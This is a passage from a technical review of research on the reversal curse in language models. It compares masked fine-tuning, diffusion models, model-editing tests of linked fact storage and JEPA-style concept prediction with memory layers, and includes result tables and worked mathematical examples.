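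Masking every token fails because the prompt then contains almost no information about the text, so training is ordinary next-token prediction. Masking no tokens also fails, because the model can copy the answer from the prompt without learning the fact. Between these extremes, Pan and colleagues found that fixed rates of 50% and 75% could work as well as random ones. Kitouni and colleagues found that every fixed rate did badly, but they trained their models from scratch. Pan and colleagues suggest that a diffusion model needs varied rates to learn how to fill gaps, but that once it can fill them, it doesn't need varied rates to learn new facts.

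### Results on invented and recent facts

Pan and colleagues tested four autoregressive models that could already follow instructions (two Llama and two Qwen models, with 3 to 8 billion weights) and the diffusion model LLaDA. They used three datasets:

- **Fictitious celebrities:** 60 statements from Berglund and colleagues' data, half with the name first and half with the description first. Each has 30 paraphrases.
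- **Biographies:** 100 invented people, described in six sentences each. The name appears only in the first sentence, and reverse queries give three later details and ask for the name. Each biography has five paraphrases.
- **Wikipedia:** the opening sections of 94 articles about events in 2025, which were too recent for the models to know much about. GPT-o3-mini wrote the questions and ten paraphrases of each article.

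The score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the model's response. These are the results for Llama 8B and LLaDA, in per cent:

| Training | Name first, reverse | Description first, reverse | Biographies, forward | Biographies, reverse | Wikipedia, forward | Wikipedia, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, plain | 0.0 | 2.7 | 12.1 | 0.2 | 37.7 | 28.2 |
| Llama, plain, with paraphrases | 0.4 | 7.1 | 96.2 | 0.1 | 68.5 | 39.6 |
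| Llama, reverse training | 12.5 | 8.8 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 60.9 | 42.5 |
| Llama, masked | 94.9 | 92.3 | 97.1 | 59.8 | 98.0 | 93.0 |
| Llama, masked, with paraphrases | 99.6 | 83.2 | 96.5 | 81.6 | 90.5 | 79.4 |
| LLaDA | 91.3 | 79.0 | 89.2 | 69.6 | 90.8 | 77.8 |
| LLaDA, with paraphrases | 99.4 | 97.3 | 99.1 | 85.7 | 90.0 | 78.5 |

Masked fine-tuning raised Llama's reverse score from 0.2% to 59.8% on biographies and from 28.2% to 93.0% on Wikipedia. The other three models improved by similar amounts. Masked fine-tuning also worked on celebrities introduced by their descriptions, where BICO had failed. This fits the idea that BICO failed partly because its masking rate was low.

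The forward scores are just as important in practice. After ordinary fine-tuning on only one wording of each biography, Llama can answer few questions in either direction, whereas masked fine-tuning gets high scores from a single wording. Earlier reversal experiments, including those on BICO and shuffling, used the celebrity data with 30 paraphrases of each statement.

With plain training, paraphrases that keep the original order improve scores on forward queries but hardly improve them on reverse ones. For the Wikipedia articles, Pan and colleagues also tried paraphrases that rearranged the information. These raised the plain Llama's reverse score to 62.8%, far below the 93.0% that masking achieved with only the original text.

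In all four models, adding paraphrases to masked fine-tuning improved reverse scores on biographies but lowered them on Wikipedia. The drop may come from the scoring, because a model loses points when it answers correctly in the words of a paraphrase. GPT-o3-mini wrote the Wikipedia questions using exact words from the articles, but the paraphrases replace those words with synonyms. For example, one paraphrase changes the "first" mosque in an area to the "inaugural" one.

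The reverse training baseline is Golovneva and colleagues' method of also training on reversed text with names kept intact. It scored 1.1% on reverse queries about the biographies, but the same model scored only 18.0% on forward queries, so it had trouble answering questions about them in either direction. Plain training needed paraphrases to overcome this problem. Pan and colleagues don't report reverse training with paraphrases, so the baseline is weak evidence about how well the two methods handle reversal.

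### What a high score means

The scoring also favours long answers, because a response gets full marks if it contains all the right words anywhere in it. Many of the sample answers that Pan and colleagues publish recite an entire passage. Early in training, a masked model gave a one-sentence answer when asked the date of a hockey tournament. Its best checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) replied with the whole article, including who won the bronze medal. Articles were at most 125 tokens long and answers could be up to 128, so reciting the right article would answer almost any question about it.

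Plainly trained models also recite, so reciting doesn't explain the advantage of masking. A model that recites the right biography when given three details from later in the text has also found the name from those details, which plainly trained models almost never do. But the Wikipedia score mostly shows that a model can retrieve an article from a clue anywhere in it, which may not require inverting any individual fact. Pan and colleagues also chose each model's best checkpoint by its accuracy on the test questions, which inflates all the scores somewhat.

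Coda-Forno and colleagues repeated masked fine-tuning with Gemma-3, a 4-billion-weight model from Google, and got weaker results. The model scored 45.0% on reverse queries about the fictitious celebrities and 16.7% on comparisons between nonsense words, both far below the scores of the much smaller BERT-Large. Masked fine-tuning did reach 99.5% on a large set of symbolic facts. For the celebrity queries, they counted correct names instead of overlapping words, which may account for some of the gap from Pan and colleagues' 90% or more. The model and training settings also differed, so it is hard to say how much of the gap comes from the scoring.

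If training never hid the source, reverse accuracy was 0%, as with BERT, in this case because the model could always copy the source from the prompt. Hiding the source at least some of the time was nearly enough for the model to learn the reversal, which was not true of BERT.

### Mathematics and larger datasets

Pan and colleagues adapted the method to worked maths solutions. The prompt contains the problem and a masked copy of its solution, and the loss counts only the tokens that are hidden in the copy. Accuracy on two standard tests was, in per cent:

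| Model | Test | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Masked fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | GSM8K | 68.6 | 68.6 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3B | MATH | 25.8 | 28.1 | 29.0 |
| Qwen 4B | GSM8K | 59.1 | 77.6 | 78.9 |
| Qwen 4B | MATH | 17.4 | 37.6 | 37.9 |

Masking scored higher in every comparison, but only Llama's gain on GSM8K is large. The other gains are between 0.3 and 1.3 points and could be due to chance, especially since Pan and colleagues again reported the best test score from each training run.

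In a later version of the paper, Pan and colleagues train on 1.2 million knowledge-heavy examples. They report that masked fine-tuning gave the best accuracy of any fine-tuning variant on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 difficult science questions. This is useful evidence that the method works on more than a few hundred short texts, but the test is small and measures scientific knowledge and reasoning, not reversal.

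### New objective or data augmentation

Lv and colleagues object that augmenting data with reversed facts "merely encourages the model to memorize reversed data". The same objection could apply to masked fine-tuning, because its loss is still next-token prediction and only the prompt text is new. Masked fine-tuning also counts as data augmentation under the definition in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), which covers changes to the model's inputs and labels, including masking, that leave its architecture and loss function unchanged.

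Even diffusion training can be described this way. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) points out that masking can turn a text of $L$ tokens into $2^L$ different inputs, compared with $L$ in left-to-right training. Masked fine-tuning uses many of these inputs. The model that recited the hockey article trained for 5,120 steps on 64 texts at a time, or about 3,500 masked copies of each article.

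Pan and colleagues argue that the benefit comes from the objective, not from varied prompts. To test this, they replaced the masked copy with random tokens, and accuracy fell to the level of plain fine-tuning. This result rules out variety alone as the explanation. But the test doesn't distinguish masked fine-tuning from augmentation that reorders text, since reordered text also gives the model useful information about the source before the model predicts it.

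*Mask-Enhanced Autoregressive Prediction* (Zhuang et al., 2025) adds input masking to next-token training and reports that models become better at finding information in the middle of a long prompt. There is no reason to expect masking by itself to fix reversal, because hiding some of the earlier tokens doesn't show the model any later ones.

Evidence on whether masking helps models learn from limited data is mixed. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) identifies random masking of the input as the main reason that diffusion models learn so much from repeated text. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, autoregressive models with masked inputs still overfitted, fitting the training text at the expense of new text. Neither result shows whether a model can retrieve a source from its target.

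The fine-tuning task also affects how much a model learns from a text. In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues fine-tuned models on the same facts through different tasks. Models retained 48% of the knowledge from answering questions and filling in blanks, but only 17% from translation and 20% from converting text into a structured data format. This is probably because a model that is translating has the facts in its prompt and doesn't need to store them, much like a model trained with a masking rate of zero.

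For reversal, the predictions that masked fine-tuning trains matter more than whether it counts as an objective or as augmentation. Like an any-order loss, it trains the model to predict the source with the target in context. Unlike written augmentation, it needs no helper model, marked names or list of inverse relations. However, like any-order losses, it never combines facts from separate documents, which many multi-hop questions require.

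## Whether a repaired model holds one fact or two

A model that can name both Tom Cruise's mother and Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son may draw both answers from one stored fact, or from two that it learned separately. Accuracy is the same either way. Correcting a single stored fact would correct both answers, but if there are two, changing only one could leave the answers contradicting each other. A new objective also saves less training if the model still has to learn each fact twice.

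Coda-Forno and colleagues examined the internal states of models that can answer reverse queries and concluded that these models store the two directions of a fact as separate entries. Experiments that changed what the models were trained to predict support this conclusion better than the measurements of internal states do.

### Datasets and scores

The study compared next-token prediction, BERT's masked language modelling, and masked fine-tuning, in which a model reads a masked copy of a text before writing out the original. It used Berglund and colleagues' fictitious celebrities and three datasets from Lampinen and colleagues:

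| Dataset | Example | Contents | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | "A > B" | 1,000 entities, 20 relations and their inverses | Small transformers trained from scratch |
| Nonsense Entities | "femp are more dangerous than glon" | 100 comparisons, each in 10 training examples | BERT-Large, Gemma-3 4B |
| Fictional Celebrity | "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" | Invented names and descriptions | BERT-Large, Gemma-3 4B |
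| Semantic Structure | "gruds are a type of abmes" | A hierarchy of 110 categories with made-up names | BERT-Large, Gemma-3 4B |

Training included other facts in both orders, so the models could learn how to reverse a relation. It gave the test facts in the forward order only. Next-token prediction scored close to zero on the reverse queries. For the other two objectives, the paper gives exact scores on three of the datasets, in per cent:

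| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Masked fine-tuning | Source never masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Reversal | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense Entities | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Fictional Celebrity | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

Masked language modelling performs better, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. BERT-Large and Gemma differ in size, pretraining and attention. Even the small models differ in attention, which is bidirectional for masked language modelling and causal for masked fine-tuning.

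Gemma's 45.0% on the celebrities is also surprisingly low. *Closing the Data-Efficiency Gap Between Autoregressive and Masked Diffusion LLMs* (Pan, Hahami and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their paper on masked fine-tuning, reports 90–97% for four other models. Model size probably doesn't explain the difference, since two of those models have only 3 and 4 billion weights, but Gemma may differ in other ways.

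The difference in scoring explains at most part of the gap, unless Gemma's answers were long. Pan and colleagues score overlapping words, so "Daphne" alone earns half marks for "Daphne Barrington". If Gemma had got one of two words right in every answer that Coda-Forno and colleagues marked wrong, its score would rise only from 45.0% to 72.5%. Long answers could raise it further, because overlap scoring favours them.

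The training settings are at least as likely a cause. Pan and colleagues tried several learning rates on these same celebrities, settled on values between 0.000003 and 0.000005 for masked fine-tuning, and reported results from the checkpoint with the best test accuracy. They also found that mixed numerical precision improved performance by around 30%, so such details can matter a lot. Coda-Forno and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.00002 for 100,000 steps. They also gave Gemma a plain sentence to complete, while Pan and colleagues asked questions in the chat format their models had already been trained on. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require a rerun with matched settings.

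### What training has to hide

The zeros in the last column come from training that used "A [M] B" and "A > [M]" but never "[M] > B", which hides the source. On Simple Reversal, where each fact is three tokens long, masked fine-tuning gave some reverse accuracy whenever training sometimes hid the source, but masked language modelling succeeded reliably only when training also hid the target.

The position of the blank may explain the difference. It comes first in "[M] > B" but last in the reverse query "B < [M]". If training only hides the first token, a BERT-style model is never trained to fill the last position. Under masked fine-tuning, the model writes out the whole sentence every time, so it is trained on every position.

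The repaired models seem to have learned more than a loose association between two names. Given "B > [M]", which keeps the relation but puts B in the source's place, they never answered A. On Simple Reversal this mistake is easy to avoid, because training taught them a different answer to "B > …". But the models also never answered "femp" when asked what glon are more dangerous than. Coda-Forno and colleagues concede in an appendix that, judged by behaviour alone, masked language modelling could therefore count as latent learning, and they call the question of separate memories "an implementation debate".

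### Distances and difference vectors

For the internal measurements, the researchers looked at the feed-forward blocks of the transformer, which process each position separately after attention and which earlier research had interpreted as a kind of key–value memory. They recorded the activity in these blocks at the place where the model is about to give its answer. For "A > …" the answer is B, and for "B < …" it is A. They compared the resulting lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, by cosine distance:

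$$d(u,v) = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way and 1 if they are perpendicular. If a model used a single representation of each fact for queries in both directions, the forward and reverse states should be close together. Averaged over 20 facts, they were far apart under both objectives. In the BERT-style model, a fact was about as far from its reverse as from unrelated facts.

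Two distant states could still be connected by a fixed step, as in the well-known finding that the vector for "king" minus "man" is close to "queen" minus "woman". To look for such a step, Coda-Forno and colleagues computed two kinds of difference for each held-out fact:

$$\Delta_{\text{rev}} = h(\text{fact}) - h(\text{its reverse}), \qquad \Delta_2 = h(\text{fact}) - h(\text{another fact})$$

Here $h$ is the internal state. The other fact had the same source, the same relation or neither. A linear probe, a simple classifier that can only draw a flat boundary, was then used to test whether $\Delta_{\text{rev}}$ could be distinguished from $\Delta_2$.

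After masked fine-tuning, the probe could not distinguish a reversal from a jump to an unrelated fact or to a fact with the same relation. In the BERT-style model, it mostly confused reversals with jumps to other facts about the same source. Coda-Forno and colleagues infer that both models store the reverse of a fact as an additional entry and have no reusable operation for reversing facts.

The two measurements conflict on how the entries are organised. The distances show facts with the same source clustering more strongly after masked fine-tuning, whereas the probe indicates that the BERT-style model is the one organised around entities. The paper's conclusion adopts the probe's result without reconciling it with the distances. The BERT-style probe result is also mild evidence of a link between a fact and its reverse, because they look related in the same way as two facts about the same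 source.

### A shared store that would fail both tests

The researchers acknowledge that their probe can't rule out a nonlinear link between the two directions. A more basic problem is that the state just before an answer has to reflect that answer. One state is about to produce B and the other A, so they should differ even if both come from the same stored fact. The BERT-style control doesn't address this, because it compares the state for a fact with B masked and with B visible, and B is the right token in both cases.

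A small example shows how a single store could fail both tests. Suppose each fact $i$ has a source vector $a_i$ and a target vector $b_i$, all of length 1 and perpendicular to one another. One matrix holds every fact:

$$M = \sum_i a_i b_i^\top$$

A forward query computes $M^\top a_1 = b_1$, and a reverse query computes $M b_1 = a_1$. Deleting the term $a_1 b_1^\top$ from $M$ removes both answers, so this is one fact in any useful sense. Yet the distance between the two results is 1, the same as for two unrelated answers. If sources and targets come from the same pool of entities, $b_1 - a_1$ and the corresponding differences for other reversals have no common direction that a linear probe could detect.

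The masking results are harder to reconcile with such a store. If a model used the score $a^\top M b$ for queries in both directions, training it to predict B from A would raise the correct pair's score and so help with the reverse query too. But in the experiments, hiding targets but never sources left reverse accuracy at 0%. A BERT-style model that never had to predict B likewise scored 0% on the forward query.

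But those zeros come from models trained in only one direction. A network trained in both directions might still merge what it learned, and the distance and probe results are too weak to rule this out. The distances cover only 20 facts, and the paper doesn't give the number of examples used to train the probe or name the dataset used for either measurement. The notation suggests Simple Reversal, where nearly every reverse query succeeds. On the nonsense words, masked fine-tuning would have left most reverse facts missing, so there would be no stored reverse fact to compare with the forward one.

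### One weight for two positions

The finding of two entries seems to contradict *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, which explains reversal by a single stored weight. The contradiction comes mostly from the word "forward". In that paper, "[M] is B" is a forward example because the words stand in their training order. But it gives the target and asks for the source, which makes it a reverse query in the sense used here. The weight that the theory describes serves two arrangements of the same reverse query:

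| Query | Weight used | Training that strengthens it |
|---|---|---|
| "A is [M]" | $Y[B,A]$ | Predicting B with A visible |
| "[M] is B" | $Y[A,B]$ | Predicting A with B visible |
| "B is [M]" | $Y[A,B]$ | Predicting A with B visible |

So the one-layer theory also has two entries per fact, one for each direction. The model can learn the second entry from "[M] is B" and reuse it for "B is [M]". This is generalisation, because the model never trains on the reversed sentence, but it is narrower than deriving the reverse fact from training on the forward query.

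Both accounts also require the model to have predicted A from B. In the theory, $Y[A,B]$ rises only when training hides A and leaves B visible. The ablation should do slightly worse than no training, because when training hides only the relation, the column for B gains support for the relation and loses support for A.

### Editing one fact and checking the other

A more direct test is to change a fact in one direction and see whether the answer in the other direction changes too. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, using left-to-right models trained from scratch on 1,000 invented families. The training data included every relation for half of the families. For the other half, it gave the parents' sons and daughters but left out each person's father and mother.

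All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. Those with little weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, failed on the missing parents. With stronger weight decay, some models still failed and others were almost always right.

Kim and colleagues then found that they could identify who was related to whom from a successful model's representations of people. They used a score much like the one in the matrix example, $s^\top M_r\, o$, where $s$ and $o$ are vectors for the two people and $M_r$ is a matrix for the relation. Accuracy peaked above 95% in the middle layers. Swapping the matrix's rows and columns turns a relation into its inverse, so the matrix for "husband" can also identify wives. A probe that looked for a constant step from one person to the other had an accuracy near or below one in three, the rate for guessing within a family. This shows that a model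 can link two directions without a fixed step between them, although the probe compared representations of people's names rather than states before an answer.

The edits supported the same conclusion. In models with the matrix structure, changing one fact also changed its reverse and other facts that depended on it, while in models without it the edited fact changed but the related ones did not. This is much better evidence for linked storage than closeness between vectors, because it shows whether altering one answer changes the other.

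The result may not carry over to ordinary facts. Everyone in a family shares a family name, so each question narrows the search to ten people, and half of the families show the complete pattern of relations. These models also learned by next-token prediction, so their success doesn't show that masking produces linked facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues did not edit their models. Their conclusion could be tested directly by editing the models trained on Simple Reversal, which answer nearly every reverse query correctly under both masking objectives.

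If the entries turn out to be separate, the researchers suggest linking them with new objectives or architectures, for example through shared keys or a penalty for inconsistent answers.

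## Predicting concepts instead of words, with memory layers

If masking teaches a model the two directions of a fact separately, a deeper fix would make one direction follow from the other. Wang and Sun propose a model that predicts concepts instead of words and represents an entity the same way whether the entity appears in the input or is being predicted. They argue that earlier remedies work around the reversal curse with special data augmentation or non-causal masking.

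They conjecture that the curse is a case of the binding problem, an old question in cognitive science and neuroscience about how a brain or network ties together the separate signals that belong to one thing. They suggest two reasons why a transformer fails to bind concepts. The first is inconsistency, where the model represents Mary Lee Pfeiffer one way when it reads her name and another way when it is about to produce it. The second is entanglement, where the representations of different people share weights, so learning something about one person interferes with what the model has learned about another.

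### One vector per entity

To test the first idea, Wang and Sun gave a standard transformer a single embedding for each entity, so it didn't have to build a representation of a person from the tokens of a name. The training data still included some entities' facts in both directions, to teach the inverse relations, but gave the other entities' facts in only one direction. The test asked for those facts in the opposite direction.

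They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank. The model ranks all the candidate answers for each of $N$ queries, and the score averages one over the rank of the right answer:

$$\text{MRR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

A right answer scores 1 if ranked first, 0.5 if second and 0.1 if tenth. Ranking 1,000 candidates at random would score about 0.007.

The transformers had mean reciprocal ranks between 0.81 and 0.98 on the missing directions. Most other reversal studies report accuracy, the share of answers ranked first. An answer that isn't ranked first scores at most 0.5, so a mean reciprocal rank of 0.81 corresponds to an accuracy of at least 62%, and 0.98 to at least 96%. When the models had to read and write names, every variant scored 0.0%.

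A small example shows why a single vector per entity can help. Suppose the model stores each entity $X$ as a vector $e_X$ and each relation $r$ as a matrix $R_r$, and predicts the target of "A r B" as $R_r\, e_A$. Training on the fact then pushes the vectors towards

$$R_r\, e_A = e_B$$

From the entities shown in both directions, the model can learn that the matrix for the inverse relation undoes the first one. Applied to B, it gives

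$$R_{r^{-1}}\, e_B = R_r^{-1} R_r\, e_A = e_A$$

Let $R_r$ be a quarter turn to the left. If A is $(1, 0)$, training places B at $(0, 1)$, and a quarter turn to the right takes B back to A. The model never trained on this reverse query, but training on the forward fact set the positions of A and B relative to each other, and the model learned the rule for going back from the other entities. Swapping the rows and columns of a rotation matrix gives its inverse, as it did for the relations in Kim and colleagues' invented families.

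The argument fails in the simplest case of inconsistency, where the model uses one vector, $e_B$, when it reads B and a separate vector, $u_B$, when it predicts B. Training then gives $R_r\, e_A = u_B$, which doesn't constrain $e_B$.

It is less clear why Wang and Sun's transformers succeeded where others with one token per entity failed. Zhu and colleagues' theorem need not apply, because a shared vector would link each entity's row and column in the storage matrix. The failure of Coda-Forno and colleagues' small transformers is harder to explain. Their symbolic training data included thousands of facts in both orders, yet with next-token prediction they still scored close to zero. One token per entity is therefore not enough, and details such as how a network relates its input and output embeddings may matter a great deal.

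### How an update to one person reaches another

Names bring in the second problem. The model has to compute a vector for "Maria Lindberg" from the tokens of her name, using weights that it also uses for everyone else. Take the last step of that computation, in which a weight matrix $W$ turns the activations $a_i$ of a layer of neurons into the concept vector for person $i$:

$$c_i = W a_i$$

Suppose the model trains on a fact about person 1, and the loss has the gradient $g$ with respect to $c_1$. The gradient with respect to the weights is $g\, a_1^\top$, so a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes them by

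$$\Delta W = -\eta\, g\, a_1^\top$$

This changes the vector of every person $j$, including people the training example didn't mention:

$$\Delta c_j = \Delta W\, a_j = -\eta\, g\,(a_1 \cdot a_j)$$

The change has the same direction for everyone, but its size depends on the overlap $a_1 \cdot a_j$, which is large when two people activate the same neurons.

Consider a layer of five neurons. Two respond to "Maria Lind", one to each of the endings "berg" and "gren", and one to a different name altogether. A training step on Maria Lindberg, with $-\eta g = (0.2, -0.1)$, has these effects:

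| Person | Activations | Overlap with Lindberg | Change to the concept vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Lindberg | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 3 | (0.6, −0.3) |
| Maria Lindgren | 1, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 2 | (0.4, −0.2) |
| Peter Okafor | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | (0, 0) |

Two thirds of the update meant for Lindberg also reaches Lindgren, so teaching the model who Lindberg's husband is also moves it most of the way towards giving Lindgren the same husband.

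Ordinary memorisation can survive this interference. When a fact about Lindgren next comes up in training, the damage raises the loss, and the resulting update helps repair it. With enough passes, the model can fit every training example. A reverse query that never appears in training gets no such repair. The model can answer it only if the concept vectors are in the right places for other reasons, so interference that does little harm to forward recall could still ruin reversal.

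A table of embeddings is the extreme case without leakage, because each entity activates only its own row and the overlap between any two entities is zero. The first experiment therefore removed two suspected causes at once, inconsistency and entanglement, so its success can't show which matters more.

### Comparing concepts instead of writing names

Wang and Sun address inconsistency with a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Yann LeCun proposed this kind of model in 2022, and its best-known uses are in images and video. A JEPA's encoder turns an input into a vector, and its predictor predicts the vector of the missing part rather than the raw content.

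For a fact about two people, the encoder reads A's name and produces $c_A$. The predictor takes $c_A$ and the relation, and produces a guess $p$. The encoder also reads B's name and produces $c_B$, and the loss rewards the model if $p$ is closer to $c_B$ than to the vectors of other entities. In its simplest form, this contrastive loss, called InfoNCE, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(p \cdot c_B)}{\sum_{C} \exp(p \cdot c_C)}$$

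where the sum runs over B and a selection of wrong candidates. It looks much like the next-token loss, but the options are computed concept vectors instead of entries in a fixed vocabulary. B's vector as a prediction target is now the vector the model gets from reading B's name, as the turning example requires.

The wrong candidates also prevent a trivial solution. If the loss only measured the distance between $p$ and $c_B$, the model could reduce it to zero by giving every entity the same vector. Under the contrastive loss, with four candidates and identical vectors, the right answer has a probability of only 1/4, and the loss is 1.39. If $p \cdot c_B$ is 2 and the other three products are 0, the probability rises to 0.71 and the loss falls to 0.34.

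With this design, the model learned reversal from names, where all the standard variants had scored 0.0%. Wang and Sun say it is the first to break the reversal curse without special augmentation or non-causal masking. That is a fair description of the loss, but the training data still include many other facts in both directions.

The test is also somewhat easier than writing an answer, because a JEPA predicts a vector and the test scores it by finding the nearest known entity. A question-answering system would need another component to turn the vector into "Daphne Barrington", and that component would have to produce names that may have appeared in its training only as sources.

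### Why facts suit this loss better than ordinary text does

Predicting vectors works much less well on general text. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) found this with a JEPA trained on masked sentences. The JEPA's loss is the squared distance between the predicted vector and the target. For a given context, this loss is lowest when the model predicts the average of all the possible targets, weighted by their probability. If a blank is equally likely to hold a word at $(1, 0)$ or one at $(0, 1)$, the best prediction is $(0.5, 0.5)$, which may not correspond to any word.

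The model can lower its loss further by moving the possible targets closer together, which throws away the distinctions between them. Dinh and Vo saw signs of this when they trained a network the size of BERT-Large on 100,000 sentences and compared it with an image JEPA trained in a similar way. For each blank, they sampled 16 completions to estimate how widely the plausible targets were spread. Partway through training, the spread was about twice as large for text as for images. The text model then became unstable, and its representations of new sentences shrank into a few directions. The same sequence appeared in five runs with different samples of text.

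They also pretrained models on 3 million sentences and used the frozen representations for other tasks. The text JEPA scored 50.0% on judging whether film reviews were positive and 33.3% on a three-way test of whether one sentence follows from another, both no better than chance. A BERT model trained on the same amount of text scored 81.9% and 59.7%.

This does not undermine Wang and Sun's result, because a relation such as "wife" usually leaves one right answer, so the predictor has a single target vector. The contrastive loss also discourages collapse, and Dinh and Vo list such losses among the possible remedies. But "Name a film Tom Cruise has starred in" has dozens of right answers, and a predictor that returns one vector can't match them all if they lie far apart. Such cases would come up constantly in training on whole documents.

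### Memory layers

Sharing the encoder between the two roles makes an entity's representation consistent, but the encoder still computes it from a name, so updates can still leak between names. The overlap formula suggests that names with more tokens in common should leak more, because they activate more of the same neurons. A wider layer should reduce accidental overlap, because the cosine of the angle between two random activation vectors of $n$ numbers is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ in size, so making the layer four times wider halves it. Width should have less effect on overlap from shared tokens, since names like Maria Lindberg and Maria Lindgren remain similar however many neurons represent them. The effect of depth is harder to predict, because extra layers give the network more room to build a concept out of tokens but also add weights that all names share.

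Wang and Sun varied the overlap between names and the depth and width of the network, and they read the results as support for the entanglement account. They then added memory layers, which reduce overlap by design. A memory layer holds a large table of slots, each with a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The network computes a query $q$, compares it with the keys, selects the few best matches $T$ and returns a weighted sum of their values:

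$$c = \sum_{i \in T} s_i\, v_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i)}{\sum_{j \in T} \exp(q \cdot k_j)}$$

The weights $s$ take the place of the activations in the earlier derivation. Updating the values to fit person 1 changes person 2's vector by $-\eta\, g\,(s_1 \cdot s_2)$, which is zero if the two people use different slots.

With a big enough table, two names will probably use different slots. If each name uses 32 of 100,000 slots, chosen at random, two names share about 0.01 slots on average. In an ordinary layer of 2,048 neurons where each name activates a random half, two names share about 512 neurons. In practice, the slots aren't chosen at random. Similar names, such as "Maria Lindberg" and "Maria Lindgren", may produce similar queries and land on the same slots, so training must separate them. All names also share the weights that compute the queries, so an update for one name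 can still affect others.

Memory layers improved the JEPA's generalisation further. A larger table also adds weights, which could have helped on their own, so Wang and Sun compared models with and without memory layers at about 61 million weights each. Memory layers did not help a standard transformer trained to predict tokens. This fits the claim that the two causes are distinct, since reducing interference between entities is of little use if the model still has no consistent vector for each of them.

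If the vectors work as in the turning example, the model uses one stored arrangement of A and B to answer both queries. Editing the fact in one direction should therefore change it in the other, as it did in Kim and colleagues' successful models.

### Arithmetic from stored facts

Wang and Sun also claimed in the abstract of their paper's first version, from April 2025, that reversal enables a new way of combining stored facts. The version published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026 omits this claim from the abstract but keeps the experiment, which has its own section and appendix.

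The experiment uses large arithmetic problems in which many equations link unknown quantities. The model solves them by forward chaining in its weights: as each fact arrives, it works out what follows from it and stores the result, before anyone has asked a question. Take three equations:

$$y = x + 4, \qquad z = y + 2, \qquad x = 3$$

When the model learns that $x$ is 3, it has to find the stored equation that uses $x$. That equation defines $y$ in terms of $x$, so retrieving it from $x$ reverses the order in which it was stated. The model can then store $y = 7$, look up what uses $y$, and store $z = 9$. Answering a later question about $z$ takes only one retrieval.

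Wang and Sun's model did better than OpenAI's o3-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the equations in their prompts and reasoned at length. The any-order losses and masked fine-tuning don't combine facts from separate documents, but this approach does, with reversal as one of the steps.

The experiment is weak evidence that such a model would beat a large language model at reasoning in general. Wang and Sun trained theirs for this type of problem, and the two competitors were general-purpose models from early 2025 that later models have overtaken. A model that can run code could also solve the equations in a few lines. The experiment is better seen as showing that forward chaining in the weights is possible. Forward chaining does its computation when facts arrive, which would be efficient if people ask many questions about the same facts and wasteful if most of the stored conclusions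 are never needed.

### What the design needs from people

Wang and Sun acknowledge two limits that prevent the method from being used on ordinary text. They tell the model where the concepts are in each training example, and they assume that each name refers to exactly one concept.

Concept boundaries are easy to mark in a synthetic sentence such as "A's wife is B". They are harder to mark in a newspaper article, where someone has to decide whether "the first woman to travel to space" is one concept or several, and whether "she" in the next sentence refers to the same concept. Reversing the training text, as Golovneva and colleagues do, requires similar decisions, but masked fine-tuning doesn't.

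The second assumption fails when people share a name, such as John Smith. An encoder given only the name must produce the same vector for every John Smith, so their facts would interfere completely. An encoder that also takes in the surrounding text could distinguish them, but it would give the same man a slightly different vector in every context, which brings back some of the inconsistency the design was meant to remove. The published abstract ends by calling for models that learn to bind concepts "with less human scaffolding".

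### Later models that predict at a higher level

Later work has applied JEPA-style losses to full-sized language models, but with other aims. Huang et al. (2026), in *LLM-JEPA*, train Llama, Gemma, OpenELM and Olmo models to predict the embeddings of two versions of the same content from each other, for example an English description and the matching code. Dinh and Vo point out that the JEPA term is only added to the ordinary language-modelling loss, and that keeping this loss protects the model from collapse. The survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) identifies the need for naturally paired data as LLM-JEPA's main limitation.

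LLM-JEPA beat standard training at turning descriptions into search patterns, writing database queries, solving school mathematics problems and classifying film reviews. *ER-JEPA* (Pu, Fan and Lian, 2026) improved on it by storing training pairs in a memory and replaying relevant ones at each step. It also added a test of open-domain questions. None of these benchmarks measures whether a model can retrieve a source from its target. Matching a description with its code also isn't the same as using one vector for a person whether they are the source or the target, so there is no strong reason to expect either method to affect reversal.

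*Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (Borazjanizadeh and McClelland, 2025) does test reversal. Its Thought Gestalt model writes one sentence at a time and compresses each finished sentence into a single vector. Later sentences can attend to these vectors but not to the earlier words. The only training loss is next-token prediction, and errors in later sentences flow back to improve the vectors of earlier ones. Cutting off that flow raised perplexity from 29.8 to 35.0.

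The test gives the model a sentence such as "The son of Michael is John" and asks it to continue "The father of John is". Borazjanizadeh and McClelland measured the log-probability of the right name, Michael, minus that of the wrong one, John. As training text grew from 12 million to 50 million tokens, this difference rose from about −2.5 to −1.1, so the wrong name went from being about twelve times as probable as the right one to about three times. A GPT-2-style model of similar size got worse up to 30 million tokens and then recovered only slightly.

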